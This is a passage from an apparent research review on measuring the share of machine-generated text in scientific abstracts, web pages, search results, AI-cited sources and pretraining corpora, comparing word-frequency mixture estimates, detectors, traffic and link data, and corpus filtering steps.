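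One possible explanation is that many authors in 2023 and 2024 had a model polish abstracts they had written themselves, which would add adjectives that models overuse without causing Pangram to classify the abstracts as machine written. Newer models may then have used fewer of those adjectives, so the word-frequency estimate levelled off while machine writing kept increasing. The study can't confirm either part, because nobody knows who wrote the abstracts.

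The two approaches also respond differently to longer texts. Pangram flagged the full text of only 58% of the papers whose abstracts it had flagged, presumably because people had written much of the rest. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate is higher for whole papers than for abstracts, because a longer text has more places where someone might have used a model.

### Errors in the machine reference text

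The mixture method requires an estimate of how often a word appears in machine texts, which depends on what people ask the model to do. In the one-word example, if the word appears in 6% of machine texts rather than 10%, the estimated share rises from 20% to 1.8 / 5, or 36%. Disagreements this large occur in practice. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 used different prompts and models to produce their reference text, and their estimates were 35% and 18%.

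The validation tests in the peer-review study don't rule out this problem. Liang and colleagues found that the method stayed accurate when they fitted it on text from one prompt and tested it on text from another, or fitted it on GPT-3.5's output and tested it on GPT-4's. But they wrote all the prompts themselves, and real reviewers may have asked the models for something different.

Newer models also favour different words. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The newer models had dropped "delve" and "intricate", while all except GPT-5 nano strongly favoured "furthermore". In real abstracts, "together" became less common and then rapidly more common, probably because older and newer models have different habits.

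An outdated reference can make growth look like decline. Suppose the machine-generated share doubles from 20% to 40%, but newer models use the word in only 4% of texts. The word then appears in 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.2% of the collection. A researcher who still assumes the old rate of 10% would estimate the share at 13%.

Geng and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting a mixture of human text and text from many combinations of model and prompt. Their estimate of how much text is in the style of GPT-3.5 rises and then falls, as we would expect if people moved to newer models. But different models produce such similar text that each one's share is uncertain, and the researchers have to keep adding new models to the mixture.

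This matters for interpreting an apparent plateau outside science. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied the mixture method to several kinds of everyday documents:

- In complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, the estimate rose from a baseline of 1.5% to 15.3% by August 2023, but only to 17.7% a year later.
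- In company press releases on the Newswire service, it was 24.3% in December 2023 and 23.8% the following September.
- In United Nations press releases, it rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 10.1% by that autumn, then more slowly to 13.7% a year later.

Liang and colleagues suggest that most people inclined to use these tools may have already started, or that text from better models may have become harder to distinguish from human writing. The word counts can't separate these explanations.

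### People who avoid or adopt a model's words

Once people know which words suggest AI writing, some take those words out. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve", "intricate" and similar words began to decline in arXiv abstracts in April 2024, just after researchers publicly linked them to ChatGPT. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but which attracts less suspicion, kept rising. Geng and Trotta doubt that a new model caused the decline, because the decline began before OpenAI released GPT-4o that May. Authors may have edited the words out or told the chatbot not to use them. When Geng and Trotta told a model not to use four words, it used them much less often but didn't stop completely.

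This rise and fall now seems to be common. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) looked for it among the words whose use changed most in computer science abstracts between 2013 and 2025. The pattern became much more frequent among style words after chatbots arrived, while its frequency changed far less among words about research topics. An estimate based on a well-known list of AI words will therefore become too low over time. Geng and Trotta recommend using common words instead, including ones that models use less than people do. For example, "is" and "are" have been declining in abstracts, and few authors would think to put them back.

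People may also start using a model's favourite words in their own writing, which causes the opposite error and makes the estimate too high. If human use of the word in the first example rises from 1% to 1.5%, the correct share is (2.8 − 1.5) / (10 − 1.5), or about 15%, but a researcher who doesn't know about the change would still report 20%.

It is hard to tell from recent writing whether people have adopted chatbots' vocabulary, because a model may have written the text, so some researchers have studied speech instead. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examines podcasts and 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. After ChatGPT's release, "delve" became more common in the talks than the paper estimates it would have been without ChatGPT. "Comprehend", "boast" and "swift" also increased. The talks are not conclusive, because an academic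 may be reading from a script that a chatbot wrote, but the study reports a consistent result for spontaneous speech in podcasts.

Speech is a limited guide to writing because many of these words are formal. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) searched 22 million words of unscripted podcast conversation for 34 words associated with AI, and some never appeared. People might start using such words in writing without ever saying them.

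Models tend to put several of the words they overuse into one text, while a person might pick up only one or two, so finding these words together is another clue that a model was used. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that such words increasingly occur in the same biomedical papers. By 2024, 59% of papers that used "delve" also used "underscore". This is only modest evidence of direct model use, because words that become more common will also appear together more often by chance.

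Kobak and colleagues expect people's own adoption of these words to have a much smaller and slower effect than direct AI editing. This is almost certainly right for "delves", because people rarely take up a word fast enough for its use to rise 28-fold in two years. It is less certain for common words such as "these", where a small change in habits affects many documents. Holzwarth and colleagues' high estimates rely on lists that include common words. They acknowledge that projecting from the years before 2023 becomes less reliable with time, and say it is unclear whether adoption or avoidance has the larger effect.

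### Style markers on the web

For their Pew survey, Bestvater and colleagues counted several signs of AI style on web pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The vocabulary column covers 27 words and phrases, including "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal". The last column covers phrasing such as "it's not just X, it's Y". All figures are uses per 10,000 words.

| Crawls from | Em dashes | Oxford commas | AI vocabulary | "Not just X" phrasing |
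|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 5.8 | 34.0 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| Late 2023 | 4.2 | 42.6 | 21.4 | 1.9 |
| Early 2024 | 5.3 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| Early 2025 | 6.3 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| Late 2025 | 8.6 | 51.1 | 28.2 | 2.7 |
| Early 2026 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 26.0 | 2.4 |

Estimates based only on vocabulary show AI writing spreading quickly in 2023 and then almost leveling off, while estimates based only on em dashes put most of the growth in 2025 and later. The share of .com pages that Pew's detector flagged more than doubled between early 2024 and early 2026, so the vocabulary count probably flattened because models changed and people edited the models' output differently.

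The table may understate recent changes because each row includes every page in the crawl dated after November 2022. A blog post from 2023 can still count in 2026. The first row is the least reliable, because its pages were at most a few months old.

### Where counting words works best

Word counts work best on a large collection of similar documents with a clean record from before ChatGPT. Biomedical abstracts are close to ideal because they have the same purpose and roughly the same length every year. The method also takes very little compute. Liang and colleagues calculate that their version needs about 68 arithmetic operations per sentence, compared with 2.7 billion for a small trained classifier, so a researcher could count words in an entire archive instead of a sample.

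In their 2024 tests, the mixture method was also more accurate than the detectors they compared it with, reducing the largest error from 6.2 to 1.8 percentage points on familiar conferences. That comparison is now out of date. On computer science papers from before ChatGPT, Pangram flagged nothing in Elazar and Antoniak's sample, while the word counts produced the false positives described earlier. The stronger reasons to count words today are that it costs less and can pick up AI editing in text that a detector would label as human.

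The web as a whole is much harder to measure because its mix of pages keeps changing. Suppose people write every page, and "vibrant" appears on 10% of travel pages and 1% of all others. If travel pages grow from 10% to 20% of a crawl, the share of pages with the word rises from 1.9% to 2.8%. If the word appears on 10% of machine-generated pages, the mixture formula would give a machine-generated share of 11%.

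No single set of instructions would also produce realistic machine text for the whole web. A chatbot will use different words for a shop owner's product description than for a student's blog post. Translated pages are another difficulty, since the words a model favours in English may have no counterpart in Thai.

A researcher could avoid much of this by dividing the web into narrower collections, such as hotel descriptions or local news stories in one language, and following the same sites from before 2022 onward. Each collection would need its own human baseline and up-to-date examples of machine text. The results would cover only those kinds of pages, but researchers could use them to check the detector-based surveys, most of which rely on Pangram.

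## Measuring what is read with traffic, search and link data

The surveys described so far weight every page equally, whether a million people have read it or nobody has. That suits a developer preparing a training corpus, because a crawler copies both kinds of page, but it doesn't show how much machine-generated text people see. Three quantities are easy to confuse: the share of web requests that bots make, the share of web text that machines wrote, and the share of what people read on the web that machines wrote.

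Suppose a web has ten pages, five of them machine written. One day it receives 57 requests from bots and 43 from people, and three of the human requests are for machine-written pages. Bots make 57% of the requests, machines wrote 50% of the pages, and about 7% of the pages people read are machine written. If only the bot requests doubled the next day, the bots' share of requests would rise to 73% and the other two figures would stay the same.

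### What bot-traffic reports count

Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* puts automated traffic at more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. Imperva sells protection against bots, and its summary of the report doesn't explain how the company distinguishes bots from people. Its parent company, Thales, says the report draws on a full year of bot activity and on the work of teams that investigate and block attacks. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) argues that security vendors' figures are high because bots concentrate on the login pages and checkouts those vendors defend.

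Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web, is more open about its method. According to its *Bot scores*, each request gets a score from 1 to 99, and anything below 30 counts as automated or probably automated. Cloudflare compares the request with known bot fingerprints and uses a machine-learning model to examine the request's headers, session and browser signals. A small script can also detect software-controlled browsers.

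All of these checks depend only on the visitor, not on the text of the page. A crawler's visit adds to the bot share and a person's visit adds to the human share, regardless of whether a person or a chatbot wrote the page. A finding that half of traffic is automated is therefore compatible with any amount of machine-written text, including none.

The bot share also depends heavily on which requests are counted. *'Bots have now passed human traffic online,' Cloudflare boss laments* (Tyson, 2026) reported a bot share of 57.5% in June 2026. TechnologyChecker reported 34.8% for the same month, using Cloudflare's public data. The higher figure probably covers only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text, and the lower one covers every kind of content. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) warns that the two measures differ. A person's browser also fetches a page's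 images, scripts and fonts, which many crawlers skip. If each human page view produced about two and a half times as many requests as a bot's, a 57.5% bot share of HTML requests would equal a 34.8% share of all requests.

Changes in classification can also change the figure. TechnologyChecker found that the bot share rose by about two points on September 24, 2026, with jumps on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Bots in three unrelated countries are unlikely to have changed their behaviour at once, so Cloudflare had probably changed what it labels as automated.

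Most of these bots are also not AI systems. In Belson's breakdown for 2025, AI bots made an average of 4.2% of HTML requests, and Google's crawler, which serves both search and AI training, made another 4.5%. Other bots made 44% in early December. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, a company engineer points out that a single question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches, so part of the growth in bot traffic comes from people asking questions through these agents.

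### Weighting pages by their links

An exposure-weighted share counts each page in proportion to how much people see it:

exposure-weighted share = Σ *v*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / Σ *v*ᵢ

Here *v*ᵢ is the number of times people view page *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the page is machine generated and 0 if it isn't. If every page had the same number of views, the formula would give the ordinary prevalence. Researchers don't have view counts for the whole web, so they need a proxy for them.

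Visokay and colleagues use PageRank, which scores a domain by the domains that link to it. In its standard form, the score of domain *i* is

PR(*i*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* Σⱼ PR(*j*)/*L*(*j*)

where *N* is the number of domains, the sum covers every domain *j* that links to *i*, and *L*(*j*) is the number of domains that *j* links to. The constant *d* is usually 0.85. The score describes an imaginary surfer who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random domain. PR(*i*) is the share of time the surfer spends on domain *i*, which is why it can serve as a rough substitute for readership.

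They sorted domains into six tiers by this score and estimated that 11.6% of pages in the top tier contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 27.5% in the lowest. The difference hardly changed when they gave every tier the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain endings (11.1% and 26.7%). The two lowest tiers, which consist of personal sites and those of small businesses and local organisations, accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

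If half of all reading took place in the top tier and half in the lowest, the exposure-weighted share would be about 20%, compared with 24% unweighted. But this assumes that people within a tier are equally likely to open machine-written and human-written pages. If each human-written page in the lowest tier gets three times as many views as a machine-written one, only 11% of the views in that tier go to machine-written pages. The tiers can't show this difference because every page takes the score of its domain, so a newspaper's front page counts the same as a 2008 court report in its archive.

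Links are also a poor guide to visits. The top tier includes WordPress.org and Wix, which provide the software behind millions of sites. Many of those sites link back to them in a footer, but few visitors click those links. People also reach pages through search engines, apps and bookmarks, none of which appear in the link graph.

Site owners can buy links as well. He, Govindan and colleagues found 32 near-identical sites, mostly machine written, that carried no advertising but linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network in which site owners pay for links to improve their search rankings. Other sites had taken over old web addresses, such as CGS.org, which once belonged to a nonprofit called the Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. A new owner can inherit the links people made to the old site, along with the PageRank that comes from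 those links.

### Machine text in search results

Search results are closer to what people read, since many visits start there. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* took the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025 and kept the English articles and listicles. A detector made by Surfer, a marketing software company, classed 14% of them as mostly AI generated, but only 7% of those in the top position. When Graphite compared an AI article with a human article from the same search, the human article tended to rank higher.

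Graphite reports that the detector wrongly flags 4.2% of human-written articles and misses 0.6% of AI articles. Correcting for these errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%. This strengthens the finding that AI articles rarely rank first, provided the detector's error rates are the same at every position.

Graphite's comparison of the 14% with its estimate that half of new articles are AI generated is weaker, because search results also include articles from before ChatGPT. If 40% of the ranking articles were published after ChatGPT's release, and a corrected 10% of all results were AI generated, then about a quarter of the newer articles would be AI generated. That is well below half but not negligible. The pairing test also doesn't match articles by age or site reputation, and both could help human articles rank higher. Graphite suspects that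 AI articles get less traffic than human ones but has not measured it.

He, Govindan and colleagues concluded instead that Bing barely penalised sites that were mostly machine written. They entered 10,000 titles from wikiHow, a site of practical instructions, into Bing between February and August 2025. Of the 18,169 sites in the results that had enough prose to classify, 13.6% were mostly machine written. These sites had a median rank of 12, against 11 for the others. For 44% of the searches, at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly machine-written site.

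The two headline figures measure different things: 14% is a share of articles, and 13.6% is a share of sites. The Bing results included 59,046 sites, most of which had too few suitable pages to classify. The mostly machine-written sites appeared about 6.1 times each, or some 15,000 times among up to 200,000 results. If people wrote all the unclassified sites, about 7.5% of Bing's results led to a machine-written site. That is not far from the corrected 10% for Google articles, and the studies differ mainly in their findings about rank.

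The unit of measurement may explain part of the difference. A mostly machine-written site can still contain older pages written by people, and Bing may have been ranking one of those. About two-thirds of the machine-written sites in the Bing results already had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. Graphite classified the article that appeared in the results, which is a more direct test. Also, Graphite found the largest gap in the first few positions, and a penalty limited to those could be missed by a median over 20 positions.

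The share of machine-written pages in search results also depends on the type of query. Many wikiHow titles describe narrow tasks that few established sites may have covered, so a machine-written guide would have less competition. In Graphite's data, the share of articles that the detector put at over 90% AI ranged from 4.5% for food to 14.1% for productivity. In a separate analysis, Graphite's *AI Content & Search*, purely AI-generated pages made up about 3% of results overall and 8% in commerce.

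Google and Bing may also rank pages differently. Google has a policy against mass-produced pages designed to manipulate its rankings. Belson reports that nearly 90% of search visits to sites on Cloudflare's network in 2025 came from Google, compared with 3.1% from Bing, so Google's results should count for far more in an estimate of what people read. But the main evidence about Google comes from a marketing firm that, as Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) notes, advises companies on their visibility in AI search. Entering the same searches into both engines and scoring the ranked pages with one detector would resolve most of the uncertainty about how their results differ.

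### Sources that AI search engines cite

Chatbots with web search choose pages for the user and cite them in their answers. In *Synthetic Sources*, Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos asked four of these chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could extract text from 19,154 of the cited pages, and Pangram's detector classed 16% of those as AI generated. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Google's Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

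The ChatGPT figure is probably too low. It matches 765 flagged pages out of all 10,453 that ChatGPT cited, including pages whose text the researchers couldn't extract. If they extracted text from the usual 73% of pages, they flagged about 10% of the pages they could check.

In another test, the detector, Pangram, missed 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI text. At that rate, and with no false positives, the true share of AI-generated sources would be 23%. But people may have written some of the 105 articles. A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram that 23 of them were human-written. If both were right about those, Pangram missed 10 of the remaining 82, or 12%, and the corrected share would be 18%.

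Graphite's search study also found that 18% of the articles ChatGPT cited were AI generated, or about 14% after correcting for the detector's errors. The choice of pages probably explains the gap from *Synthetic Sources*. Graphite kept only articles and listicles, while the four systems in that audit often cited government sites, Wikipedia and scientific publishers. The 25 most-cited domains supplied 24% of all citations but only 3% of the AI-generated sources. As in the link data, machine text was mostly on sites that few others point to.

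Neither audit measures how often people open the sources. *Synthetic Sources* counts each page once, even if a chatbot cites it in 50 answers, and many users read only the answer. That answer is machine-generated, whoever wrote the sources, but a crawl of the web doesn't capture it. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, report that people now spend only 15 minutes of every hour of online searching on the open web. They don't explain how Cloudflare measured this, but if it is even roughly right, surveys of web pages could greatly understate how much machine text people read.

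Citations also give companies a reason to publish more machine-written text. Axios describes firms that fill their own websites with pages written for chatbots to cite, including rankings that put their own products first. It also reports a simulation in which Graphite turned a model's recommendations into articles and fed them back to the model as sources. Over repeated rounds, the model became more likely to make the same recommendations. The simulation illustrates how a small number of machine-written pages could have a large influence if chatbots keep citing them, though it doesn't show that this is happening in real AI search.

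### Publishing rates and shared owners

Some evidence of machine writing doesn't depend on the text. A sudden jump in a site's output is suspicious, for example, because a person can write only so many articles in a week. He, Govindan and colleagues compared sites that had a steady flow of newly archived pages from 2020 to 2022. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new pages archived rose to 2.3 times its earlier level for the typical mostly machine-written site and fell to 0.7 times for the typical other site.

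The archive records when its crawler found a page, and the crawler may visit a site more often because the site has become popular. A publisher can also hire more writers or import an old catalogue. A jump in output is therefore a reason to look more closely at a site, but it doesn't show who wrote the pages.

Advertising accounts can reveal who owns a site. Sites that use Google's AdSense carry an identifier for the account that receives their ad revenue, so two sites with the same identifier are paid through the same account. Among sites with AdSense, 17.3% of the mostly machine-written ones shared an identifier with another site in the sample, compared with 8.8% of the rest. The largest group had 18 sites on subjects such as recipes and home life, and more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

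A shared AdSense account is very weak evidence that a site is machine written. If 10% of sites with AdSense were mostly machine written, only about 18% of the sites that shared an account would be, because ordinary publishers also run several sites. He, Govindan and colleagues also found human-written and machine-written sites under the same owner. Account identifiers are more useful for counting independent sources. A survey that counts machine-written sites with the same account as separate publishers overstates how many people decided to publish machine text.

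He, Govindan and colleagues used the detector Binoculars to decide which sites were machine written, so its mistakes also affect these comparisons. Publishing rates and ownership would be most useful on sites where detectors fail, such as those made with Wix's new builder, but nobody has yet tested them there.

### A ceiling from production

Another approach starts from the amount of text that language models produce, which limits how much machine text people can publish. Ideally, the estimate would use each provider's count of the words its models wrote. Without those counts, a rough calculation can start from the number of users, which Weiss and colleagues put at 2.5 billion worldwide.

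If each user receives 1,000 words a day, models write 2.5 trillion words a day, or about 910 trillion a year. An average Common Crawl crawl has roughly 1.6 billion pages with usable text, or just under a trillion words at an assumed 600 words per page. Models would produce more than that in half a day, so the upper bound on the machine-written share of the crawl is 100%, which doesn't narrow the estimate. Even at 100 words per user per day, a year's output would be almost a hundred times the size of the crawl.

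Most of this output is private, such as answers to questions, computer code, emails and discarded drafts. A useful ceiling therefore requires an assumption about how much of it ends up on public pages. If people publish one word in 10,000 and the crawl captures all of it, a year's output could fill about 10% of the crawl. At one word in 1,000, it could fill 95%. To match Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24%, people would have to publish about one word in 4,000, if machine-written pages are as long as other pages. Nobody knows the real fraction to within a factor of ten, so the calculation can't distinguish between any of the published estimates.

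The amount of machine-written text online could exceed even the starting figure, which leaves out companies that generate pages automatically, without anyone chatting to a model, and people who run open models on their own computers. A site owner can also paste one generated paragraph into 10,000 product pages, so the web can contain more machine-written words than models produced. Exact output totals from every provider would remove the need to guess words per user, but not the much larger uncertainty about how much of that output is published and copied.

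## Finding machine text in a pretraining corpus

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages in Common Crawl contained AI text in August 2026. Developers train on what is left of such crawls after several processing steps, which usually remove most of the pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's description of one of its open models, reports that the first filters cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion. The usual steps select pages by length, language and style, without checking who wrote them. Machine-generated pages differ from human ones in all three, so their share of the finished corpus can be well above or below their share of the crawl.

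A simple formula describes the effect of any step. If it keeps a fraction *k*ₘ of the machine-generated pages and *k*ₕ of the human ones, then

odds after = odds before × *k*ₘ / *k*ₕ

where the odds are the number of machine-generated pages divided by the number of human pages. A step that keeps both kinds equally often leaves the share unchanged, even if it removes 90% of the crawl.

### How each processing step changes the share

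Developers first use software to extract the main text of each page, then drop pages with too little text left. He, Govindan and colleagues took 50 million pages that Common Crawl had labelled as English and found that only 32% had at least 200 tokens of English text after extraction. Dropping short pages probably raises the share of machine text, because machine text is about twice as common on pages of at least 300 words as on pages of fewer than 150.

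To turn the share of pages into a share of words, we can combine Visokay and colleagues' figures for each page length with an assumed average number of words:

| Words on page | Share of pages | Machine-generated share | Assumed average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–149 | 20.6% | 15% | 100 words |
| 150–299 | 25.1% | 16% | 220 words |
| 300 or more | 54.3% | 30.2% | 900 words |

The 16% follows from the other two shares and the overall estimate, which is 23.6% before rounding. With these lengths, machine-generated pages contain about 28% of the words. But this assumes that machine-generated and human pages are equally long within each group. If machine-generated pages in the longest group average 700 words, and human ones are longer so that the group still averages 900, the share of words falls to about 22%. Such a difference in length is quite possible, because the human pages include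 court judgments and whole novels.

Using language identification to keep only English pages raises the share of pages that contain AI text from 24% to 33%. The share is about 28% if developers also keep pages that mix English with another language. Language identification checks only what language a page is in. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools that feed junk text to crawlers, found that one corpus's filter had scored a page of scrambled sentences as English with 98.5% confidence.

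Most developers then apply rules that remove text unlike normal prose. He, Govindan and colleagues used the rules from Dolma, an open training corpus, which drop lines without closing punctuation and reject pages with heavy repetition, few common English words or too many bullet points. Chatbots punctuate reliably, so most of their prose should pass, although the bullet-point rule may remove some.

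Many developers also use a classifier that scores each page for quality, and some of these classifiers were trained on machine text or on a model's ratings of pages. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the good examples for the classifier used in DCLM, an open corpus, came from a synthetic set of instructions and answers and from popular explanations on Reddit. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a classifier trained with 200,000 good examples, 190,000 of them written by a language model. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational corpus, developers trained a classifier on Llama 3's ratings of web pages and used it to remove 92% of the text.

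In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much style affects these scores by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three classifiers tested gave the rewrites higher scores on average. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's mean score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5, and about 6% of the pages went from a failing score to a passing one.

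If rewriting raises a page's chance of passing the filter from 8% to 14%, the odds that a passing page is machine text rise by a factor of 1.75, and a 25% share becomes 37%. The effect would probably be smaller on real web pages, because few site owners ask a chatbot for Wikipedia's style. Subject matter may also lower the share. He, Govindan and colleagues found that mostly machine-written sites sell goods and services more often than other sites do, and an educational filter will reject many sales pages. If machine-generated pages were also half as likely to have a suitable subject, the two effects together would give a share of about 23%, close to the original 25%.

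A pipeline can discard text that its classifier favors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested text from a tool that serves crawlers freshly generated technical writing with deliberate errors. DCLM's classifier put 42.6% of this text above its cutoff, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. But DCLM's full pipeline kept 0.1% of it, while FineWeb's kept 13% and that of C4, an older corpus, kept 51%. Most of the text failed a formatting rule that rejects real technical documentation even more often. FineWeb's pipeline kept 8.7% of a sample of raw crawl pages, and C4's kept 15.3%. Only 28% of that sample was English, so the rates among English pages were probably about 31% and 54%. By that estimate, FineWeb's pipeline reduced the generated text's share of the English pages and C4's barely changed it, though these results may not apply to ordinary chatbot articles.

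### Deduplication and old crawls

Standard deduplication removes pages that share long runs of words, so it catches copied articles and templates but misses most newly generated text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found 525 pages in Common Crawl from two tools that generate new text for each page, and deduplication removed only 16 of them. It removed 124 of 179 pages from a third tool, which reuses a small pool of text.

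Some developers also remove texts that have nearly the same meaning in different words. This should remove a larger share of machine text than of human text, because machine-generated pages are more alike. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran human and machine-written YouTube comments through a pipeline with both kinds of deduplication. The pipeline kept the largest shares of the human comments and of a set that many models wrote on assigned topics or in assigned tones. It kept a smaller share when a single model wrote all the comments without an assigned topic or tone. Machine text on the web comes from several models and many prompts, so deduplication may remove less of it than of any one model's output.

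The age of the crawls can affect the share of machine text more than any of these filters. The web text for Olmo 3 comes from 104 crawls between 2013 and the end of 2024, about 15 of them made after ChatGPT's release. If machine text averaged 10% of those 15 crawls and 0% of the earlier ones, and all the crawls were the same size, it would make up 1.4% of the total. A developer who used only crawls from 2026 would start with a share about twenty times as high.

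Deduplicating across crawls removes part of this protection. Suppose Common Crawl has captured a recipe from 2014 in 40 crawls and a machine-generated recipe from 2024 in four. The machine-generated recipe accounts for 9% of the captures, but half of the recipes if the developer keeps one copy of each. Deduplicating within each crawl separately would keep all 40 old copies.

In the last step, developers mix web text with other sources, such as books, code and scientific papers, and decide how often to repeat each one. If web text makes up 60% of the mix and a quarter of that text is machine generated, then machine-generated web text makes up 15% of the mix. The other sources may add to this share, since most recent biomedical papers show signs of AI writing or editing.

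### What corpus builders have measured

*FineWeb*, Hugging Face's paper on the 15-trillion-token corpus it released in 2024, includes an early measurement. It reports how often seven expressions typical of ChatGPT, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model", appeared in each crawl. Their frequency stayed roughly constant until a crawl from early 2023 and then rose steeply. The count showed that machine text was getting through the corpus's filters, but converting it into a share of machine text would require knowing how often models used those expressions. It would also be a poor guide today, because newer models have dropped some of them.

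Public evidence about the corpora of 2025 and 2026 is mostly indirect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) expects the AI-generated share of Common Crawl to rise and supposes that its own pre-2023 pages contain little AI-generated text, but it measures neither. It also projects that unfiltered crawl text could eventually train better models than filtered text, though training might require as many as 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. If developers filtered less for that reason, the AI-generated share of their corpora would move closer to that of the crawl.

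*Anti-AI in the Wild* traced known pages into FineWeb, a released corpus. Common Crawl had captured 36 pages from one junk-text tool in two of the crawls that FineWeb uses. The researchers searched the 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of the 36. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline had kept 3% of such pages, so they should have found about one. The tool's generator is much simpler than a chatbot, but researchers could trace ordinary machine-generated pages the same way. Comparing the survival rate of those pages with that of human pages would give the ratio *k*ₘ / *k*ₕ directly.

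A developer can also run a detector on a random sample of the finished corpus, drawn by words instead of pages. The developer should then measure the detector's false positive rate on old documents from the same corpus, because filtering changes the text and a rate measured on raw web pages may be wrong. *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that a neural network could identify surprisingly well which of several open corpora a passage came from, even though all derive from Common Crawl.

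### Synthetic data that developers add on purpose

Some developers also add machine text to their corpora deliberately. Strict filters leave too little text for the largest training runs. For *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) made up part of the shortage by having a model rephrase web pages. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes rewriting pages that filters would normally discard and mixing the results with web text in equal amounts. The data company DatologyAI presents a similar approach for corpora of trillions of tokens in *BeyondWeb* (2025).

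Developers can record which model wrote each of these texts, what instructions it received and which page it started from. If one of those models turns out to have an unwanted habit, they can remove its text or use less of it. They can't do this with unlabelled machine text from a crawl, because they don't know which documents that model wrote.

One total for both kinds would hide this difference. Suppose half of a corpus is deliberate synthetic text and the other half comes from a crawl in which 25% of the text is machine generated. Machine text then makes up 62.5% of the corpus, but the developer has records for only 50%. A detector run on the finished mixture would flag both kinds, so the developer has to test the crawled half before mixing.

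Records of deliberate rewriting can also be incomplete. If the original page was machine generated, the record will list the model that rewrote it but not the one that wrote it. If someone posts a synthetic dataset online without a label, the next crawl may collect it as ordinary web text.

### Removing machine text with a detector

A developer could run a detector over the corpus and delete everything it flags. Take 1,000 pages of which 25% are machine generated, and a detector with the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for the open Pangram model, a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false positive rate of 4.5%:

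| | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine generated | 250 | 181 | 69 |
| Human written | 750 | 34 | 716 |
| All pages | 1,000 | 215 | 785 |

The filtered corpus is still about 9% machine generated (69 of 785 pages), and filtering also removed 4.5% of the human text. Running the same detector again would remove nothing more, because it has already passed all the remaining pages. For the same reason, the developer can't use it to measure how much machine text is left. That would require a different detector or a sample of known machine-generated pages.

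How much machine text remains after filtering depends heavily on the detector's sensitivity. At the 93% that Visokay and colleagues' statistical model implies for web pages, only about 2% of the filtered corpus would be machine generated. For pages with no English, where the detector caught only 36% of machine texts in tests, filtering would reduce a 17% share to roughly 12%. The machine text that remains will come disproportionately from models the detector misses, which are often new ones.

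The loss of human text is also uneven. The detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of human pages that mix English with another language. If 150 of the 750 human pages are bilingual, the filter removes about 43 of them and only 27 of the 600 English-only pages. About three-fifths of the human pages lost would then be bilingual, although bilingual pages make up only a fifth of all human pages. The false positive rate was also higher on the best-linked sites (12.9% of their English and bilingual pages) than on sites in a middle tier (9.0%), so the filter would remove a larger share of the human text from prominent sites.

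False positives cluster by website, so a filter can delete most of a site because of a quirk in its page template. For alignment, losing one community's writing may be worse than losing the same number of pages at random, since the corpus is supposed to show how a wide range of people think and write. Developers can limit the damage by setting a separate cutoff for each kind of page, based on the errors measured on old pages of that kind. They can also give flagged pages less weight instead of deleting them.

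### Dates, archived copies and trusted sources

The simplest alternative to a detector is a date cutoff. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) used only human text written before ChatGPT's release. A cutoff removes nearly all chatbot text, but it doesn't remove older machine translation, and a model trained only on text from before the cutoff would lack information about later events. The cutoff should apply to the date an archive captured the text, because a site owner can rewrite a 2019 post with a chatbot and keep the old date.

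Archived copies can be used to identify some of the old text in new crawls. If a page captured in 2026 matches a copy that the Internet Archive saved in 2021, its text existed before ChatGPT. A page without a match may be new, heavily revised or missing from the archive, so the lack of a match is not evidence of machine writing. This method also can't show that a person wrote a new page.

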